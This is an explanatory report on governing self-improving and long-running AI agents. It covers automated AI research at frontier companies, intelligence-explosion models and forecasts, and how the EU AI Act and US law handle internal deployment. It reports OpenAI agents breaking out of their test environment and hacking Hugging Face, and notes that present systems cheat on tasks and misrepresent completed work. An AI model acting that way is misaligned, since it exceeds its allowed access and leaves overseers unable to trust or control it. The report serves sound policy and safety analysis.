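# Regulating AI systems that improve themselves or run without human intervention

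## What are self-improving and continuously running AI systems, and how far have they come?

Self-improving AI systems help to build their own successors, and continuously running AI systems work for hours or days without a person approving each step. Both are now in ordinary use at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But lawmakers wrote most existing AI rules for finished products that companies release on a known date.

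Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, and it is a matter of degree. A long-running agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions over hours or days without a person approving each one. It is typically a language model with tools that let it run programs, read files and start other agents. People often conflate the two in public debate, but either can exist without the other. For example, an agent that spends a weekend reconciling a company's accounts is long-running, but the model inside it does not change. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a faster way to filter training data, checks the answer and uses it has used AI to improve AI, with a person involved at every step.

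In automated AI research, AI systems carry out research and development on AI. When agents do this work unattended, they combine self-improvement with continuous operation. A mistake in this research can matter more than an accounting mistake, because it may carry over into the next model and nobody was watching when the agent made it.

### From better tools to a closed loop

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

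Current uses of AI to improve AI start with modest tasks, such as rewriting the low-level code that runs on AI chips to make it faster, or sorting useful text from junk before training begins. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Georgetown University policy centre, notes that some people regard such uses as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". CSET itself defines the automation of AI research broadly, to include any use of AI that accelerates AI progress.

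Further along the range, a person sets a goal and an agent writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the results and tries again. The far end is full recursive self-improvement, where AI designs and trains its successors without human direction. Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the far end, so it can say "We are not there yet" while presenting pages of evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats self-improvement as something a company can measure its progress toward, with "full RSI" as the end point. If one company denies that self-improvement has arrived and another reports progress in it, they may only be using different definitions.

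A self-improving AI system need not rewrite itself while it runs. An agent that writes code for the next model ordinarily leaves its own parameters, the numbers set in training that make up most of a model, unchanged. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems expand a company's effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which expand it further. The loop involves the whole company, including its staff and data centres, and the improved model may be a different model from the one that helped build it. Software improvements feed back into research fastest because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Whether the loop would speed up or peter out is contested.

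This range has no obvious threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as a single recognisable event, and that in an important sense it is already happening, almost entirely out of public view. This makes it harder to attach a legal duty to the moment when self-improvement begins.

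### Who does what in the making of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The stages of developing one are roughly an idea, code, experiments, a training run, evaluation, internal deployment and release. AI does much more of the work at some stages than at others.

People still choose most of the research ideas. Using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Agent use grew in all six between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. To test judgement directly, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed the company's model, Claude, the work up to that point, and asked what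 it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best of April 2026. The selection favors the models, because every human choice in the set had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

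AI has taken over writing code more fully than any other step. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. Human review has become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

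The next step is running experiments, usually at small scale. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not predict how much a model would speed up a real training run, but they are still valid for comparing models.

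A more ambitious trial gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of production scale. The agents also worked around ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week, though at a little over $22 an hour, a company can easily afford the difference. The trial is good evidence that agents can search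 hard for a high score on a problem someone else has defined, but much weaker evidence that they can find methods that hold up outside the test.

If an idea survives its experiments, it may go into a full training run, the step that uses the most computing power, or compute. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform over the whole run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages: pretraining, which produces a raw model that is good at compressing text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to do things like solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Agents increasingly monitor runs and fix failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of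 training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude had found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. People still decide whether to start, enlarge or stop a run. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models after its agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

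In evaluation, staff test what the new model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI reports that it uses agents in this work, as well as in training and securing future models. But Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting completed work among the weaknesses of present systems, which limits how far a company can rely on models to evaluate one another.

The next step is internal deployment, in which a company uses a model itself, often before the public can. This closes the loop, because the new model starts work on its successor. In the first quarter of 2026, code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level. Kwa (2026) associates this rise with Mythos Preview, a model whose system card (its technical and safety report) Anthropic did not publish until April. The last step is public release. Humans still decide whether to release a model, and whether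 to deploy it at all.

### What the company figures measure

Most of what outsiders know about the level of automation comes from the companies, and the most widely cited figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It counts lines that reached the production codebase and that the company's records can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is more cautious because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote by hand. Because the two figures count different things, the gap between them is not evidence of growth over time.

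The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of code of very low value. The amount of code each engineer produces can mislead in a similar way. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

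Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated the size of the overstatement with a standard economic model. In the model, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues). If coding took up a share β of working time before AI, and code output rises by a factor M while the rest stays constant, total output rises by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that gives √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than the model assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most.

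The eightfold increase in lines may also overstate the increase in coding output. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range reduces the eightfold increase to a factor of about 4.4, and the gain in research output to a factor of about 2. People also use AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing their agents' work. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, but Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

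AI assistance speeds up a company's overall progress less than it speeds up individual researchers, because research also requires compute, and AI assistance does not add chips. Kwa cites one estimate in which overall speed grows as researcher productivity to the power 0.55. On that estimate, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make the company progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling overall speed would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

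Researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce around four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) reported a median gain in speed of 3 times, but a gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. There is reason to distrust even the lower figures, because developers in the early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had weaker tools and less practice using them, so the error may be smaller now.

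Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from about 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude completed the work autonomously with only high-level human supervision, so the other 74% includes plenty of work in which Claude took part. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind these figures, which is a weakness because the figures measure how much those same models do.

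Another common measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete alone. METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of problems, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. One of these, speeding up a trading simulation with custom chip code, takes a person about eight hours. A model's score is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 scored about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is equivalent to doubling every four months. These scores reflect how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and a 50% success rate is far below what anyone would want from an unattended system. Newer models are also becoming harder to score. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of its test, and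 by November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Many of OpenAI's research agents run for long periods, but not entirely without human intervention. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, a ratio that measures running time, not results. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at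 least one human intervention.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

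A small METR team also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

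## Could AI-driven progress outrun the institutions meant to govern it?

Legislatures and regulators often need years to respond to a new technology. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, a law that took two years to pass would take effect after 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate. Whether progress could accelerate that much depends mainly on how strongly automated AI research feeds back on itself. Chan and colleagues call an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less an "intelligence explosion". The existing evidence is consistent with either such an explosion or a speedup that soon fades, and changing one assumption about how much compute research needs can change the prediction.

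### How better AI speeds up AI research

The feedback loop works by expanding a company's effective research workforce, which could become enormous once AI could do everything human researchers do. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier AI companies now employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as current ones.

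Software gains feed back into AI development much sooner than hardware gains, so researchers have built many models of an intelligence explosion that hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating.

### The returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then software quality improves at the rate

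dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate for software quality of

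(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

The table gives one example of each case. All three start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace.

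| | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) | r = 1 (λ = β) | r ≈ 1.4 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Ninth doubling | 24 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine doublings | about 9 years | about 3.4 years | about 17 months |

The values in the last column come from Chan and colleagues, who averaged estimates from three subfields of AI. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

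If the last column continued, the infinitely many remaining doublings would all fit into about two more months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding at some point, and nobody knows how much progress would happen before then. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the one-time jump when a company goes from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones. That jump could be large even if r is below 1.

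### How good are the estimates of r?

Diminishing returns are the most familiar reason to expect the loop to fade. In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress steady has required more and more researchers. The parameter β captures this effect, so estimating r tests whether a growing AI workforce could outweigh diminishing returns.

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in the number of research papers with growth in software efficiency for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, straddle it.

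Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that contributed much to "residual connections", a technique language models depend on. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Those figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

Some errors probably make r look too high. Compute grew rapidly over the same period, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that came from bigger computers. Other errors probably make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of ordinary ones could.

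The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual version of the model, which keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

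### Compute for experiments

The 17-month calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which stays fixed however many AI researchers a company adds. How much this limit slows progress depends on whether more thought can replace more experiments, for example through better choices about what to test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute as prices changed. Whitfill and Wu used this data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers can readily make up for a shortage of compute and below 1 if they cannot. The elasticity was 2.58 when they treated compute itself as the input to research, but about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest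 models. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

With the high elasticity, software alone could produce an explosion if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. With the low one, it could do so only if a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion anyway, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their data cannot settle which elasticity is right, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute.

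Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, in which extra researchers always help but help less when compute stays fixed. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research, which would leave only a third of the original r. Their range for r would then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the acceleration would disappear. This is the strongest quantitative objection to the 17-month figure, which is itself based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

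People who expect rapid acceleration reply that small experiments can already predict much about large models, and that AI researchers could improve these predictions. If so, companies would need few full-scale experiments. Compute could also become a bottleneck only after a very large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which compute limits research, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would be far too fast for ordinary lawmaking, even though the acceleration would not be endless.

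### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly but people still had to do the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would be only ten times as fast. The equation for r leaves out this limit because it is based on full automation from the start.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when some tasks still require people. More efficient AI can do more of the work it already does, but this helps less and less while those tasks remain. More capable AI can also take over some of them, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on how quickly the share of tasks that require people shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite another model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this bottleneck, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks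 will resist automation or how much these will matter.

AI may also speed up only certain kinds of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if the code that runs on AI chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. They also think AI could become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, without improving as much at messier work.

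*State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical piece from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that AI will steadily become more reliable at many tasks but not intelligent enough to transform whole domains. Mathematics already looks like an exception. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of recent AI results in mathematics, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so these results fit the prediction by Cunningham and colleagues that progress will be uneven.

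### Slow steps in the research cycle

Some steps take time no matter how capable the researchers are. For example, developers cannot learn everything about a new method until a months-long training run has finished. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time".

An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why the length of each cycle of improvement matters. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no cycle could take less than three months, only finitely many would fit into any finite period. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle length shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely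 in practice.

Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the development cycle, continue at a high but steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and then level off. Genewein and colleagues also expect practical limits to usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when those limits would take effect. Companies may be able to avoid some of the delay of training a new model by repeatedly improving an existing one, though it is unclear how far this can go.

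Ord also points out that AI progress could be dangerous even without accelerating further. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stopped growing, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. Safety research and public debate might not speed up to match. Physical defences could lag even further behind, because AI can help design a vaccine in a few days but people still have to manufacture and distribute it.

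### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Rapid progress does not show that the loop is sustaining itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, review and the other steps to the next model, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. If an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, half of the gain survives, and research becomes 4% harder, then R is 0.5 × 10 / 4 = 1.25, so gains compound from one cycle to the next. If slow human review cut the surviving share to 30%, R would be 0.75 and the gains would fade.

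In the basic version of this model, hiring more staff or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. A company can therefore progress quickly with R below 1. It can also cross that threshold before any acceleration becomes visible. A long development cycle limits how fast gains compound. If each six-month cycle multiplies a gain by 1.5, the gain takes about ten months to double, no matter how much research the company does.

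Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements that spread from each company add 0.4 to the other's R. Their combined R is 1.1, which a regulator that examined each company separately would miss.

Burtsev does not estimate the current value of R, but Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for a closely related threshold. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9%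 per point. They would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average was probably below 9%. But that average covers more than a year, and newer models seem to help more than older ones did, so the return on the latest few points could be well above the average. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it.

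### When might AI research be fully automated?

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The update defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

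The group's views have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

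The November change rests largely on METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an internal index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup was 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded, on evidence left out of the public report, that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounted for only half, the figure would be about 1.5 times.

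Other forecasts are less precise or concern different questions. Chan and colleagues project that if the recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete continues, AI would be able to complete AI research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

Forecasts about the speed of progress have been more cautious. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in surveys of AI researchers between 2016 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely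 to be right as wrong. Most of these forecasts predate the recent rise in automated AI research.

### Measurements that could tell the cases apart

AI companies could test directly whether compute limits research progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, and checking whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would be a weaker constraint than sceptics of rapid AI-driven progress expect.

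Estimating r requires knowing how fast a company's algorithms are improving and how fast its research effort is growing. Growth in research effort depends on how the company divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Companies could also measure how much each new model raises research productivity and compare the result with the 15% threshold. Knowing the share of technical advances that come from AI would help show whether human tasks still hold research back.

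Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If these times leveled off at several months, the most extreme forms of growth would become less likely. If they kept falling, there would be less time to respond to each new model.

None of these measurements could prove that an explosion was coming or rule one out. Near the threshold, small measurement errors can change the prediction completely, and returns that are high today can fall later. Repeating the measurements over several generations of models would be more informative, because it would show whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the research was getting harder.

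## Why do existing laws fit these systems poorly?

Most of the law that applies to self-improving AI is modeled on product safety law, under which a manufacturer develops a product, checks it, puts it on the market and is responsible for its defects. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the weaknesses of recent AI laws to this model, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes mainly from use outside the company. An AI system that helps build its own successor breaks both assumptions. This causes five problems, some of which legislators have begun to address.

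### Duties begin at release

If a legal duty begins when a company releases a model, the company can use the model internally for months without owing that duty. Internal versions can also be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which companies use in research because they comply with any request, and internal agents with permission to edit experimental code or launch training runs. Companies don't give the public access to either.

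OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). More recent gaps seem shorter. Pistillo cites a METR estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. But a company can hold a model back for longer. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public because of safety concerns, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), while its own research staff were already using it. A law based purely on release would impose the fewest duties on a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

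AI systems can harm outsiders without any customer being involved. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a separate company, were two models that had gone beyond their test environment, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press.

### Approval applies to a fixed model

A product regulator examines and approves one version of a product. Companies have a reason to keep public models fairly stable, because a sudden change can break software that customers have built on them. They have much less reason to keep internal models stable. A company can retrain an internal model on its own code, connect it to other agents, or copy it into several variants that then develop separately.

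Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March it may have very different capabilities, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose. Suppose a company must report any change that improves a model's research performance by at least 10%, and it makes one 2% improvement each week. It would never have to report a change, but after 13 weeks the model would be about 29% better.

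Some important changes to an AI system do not alter the model's parameters. For example, if a company gives an agent permission to start training runs after an assessor has examined it, the agent can do things it could not do when it was assessed.

### Legislation takes longer than development

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, about five years after the proposal. A large training run may take only three months. In roughly the last two of those five years, the longest tasks that Anthropic's best models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from minutes to at least 16 hours.

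Amendments can add delays. 高 reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

Governments can move much faster when they don't need legislation. In the US, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led to an executive order in June. Officials reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August, but companies don't have to take part in the reviews.

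### People understand less of what they approve

Many safety procedures end with a person's decision, such as an engineer accepting a code change or an executive judging a risk acceptable. This protects people only if the decision-maker understands what they are approving, which becomes harder as AI produces more of the work. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code as in 2024. If they spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get about an eighth of the attention. Automated reviewers can catch many mistakes, but a person who relies on them is trusting one AI system to check another's work.

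The problem gets worse when agents direct other agents. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can call on other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on, and launch training runs that change how later systems behave. They argue that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk. A reviewer might correctly judge each of a hundred changes harmless and still miss a danger in how they interact.

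A law can require a person's approval much more easily than it can require that the person understand the decision. Suppose an AI system runs the safety tests on a new model and drafts the risk assessment. An executive could read and sign it without being able to tell whether the tests measured the right things. One proposed remedy is to audit how well staff understand their own systems.

### The company holds the evidence

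Regulators can learn about a public model from users' complaints, independent researchers and competitors. They have none of these sources for an internal model, so they depend on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper point out that this can be circular, because regulators often have to establish that the law covers the company's model before they can demand information. To establish this, they need to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do and how staff use it, and only the company has that information.

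A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, illustrates the problem. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (trained parameters), but officials would first need to know which developers to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the law, and officials might not find out unless an employee told them.

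European officials have already experienced this problem. The Commission had to reach an agreement with Anthropic to get access to Mythos, and it confirmed the agreement on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Its power to demand access began two months later. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post.

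Regulators in some other industries get information much earlier. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, and drug companies must submit detailed plans to the Food and Drug Administration before starting clinical trials.

### Does the EU AI Act cover models that stay inside the company?

The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than the US state laws do, but it is unclear whether it applies to a model that its developer never releases. This depends on the Act's distinction between models and systems. Training produces a model, and a system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions it needs to perform tasks. The Act covers systems that a company places on the EU market or "puts into service", which includes supplying one for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, however, the article on the Act's scope lists only placing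 them on the market.

Pistillo's most persuasive argument for covering internal models is based on how companies use them. To do research, a model needs access to code, compute and other tools, and connecting it to these makes it part of a system. A company that makes this system available to its own staff in the EU arguably puts it into service. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a company that puts a system containing its own model into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would then apply.

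Without this broader interpretation, the Act could cover an internal system that contained a narrow, specialised model but, strangely, exempt one that contained a more capable general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines also support the broader interpretation, because they list using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

But Recital 97 also exempts a company from these duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents qualify because its existing products would work without them. Regulators could reply that the agents are essential for creating the next product, an argument that becomes stronger as AI does more of the research. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development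 or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo considers the question open.

### The Act's exemptions for research

The Act has two exemptions for research, and both are narrower than they first appear. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This covers creating a new model, though lawyers could dispute exactly which activities count. It would not cover what the model does once the company starts using it.

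Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes the two by scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance per year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a factory.

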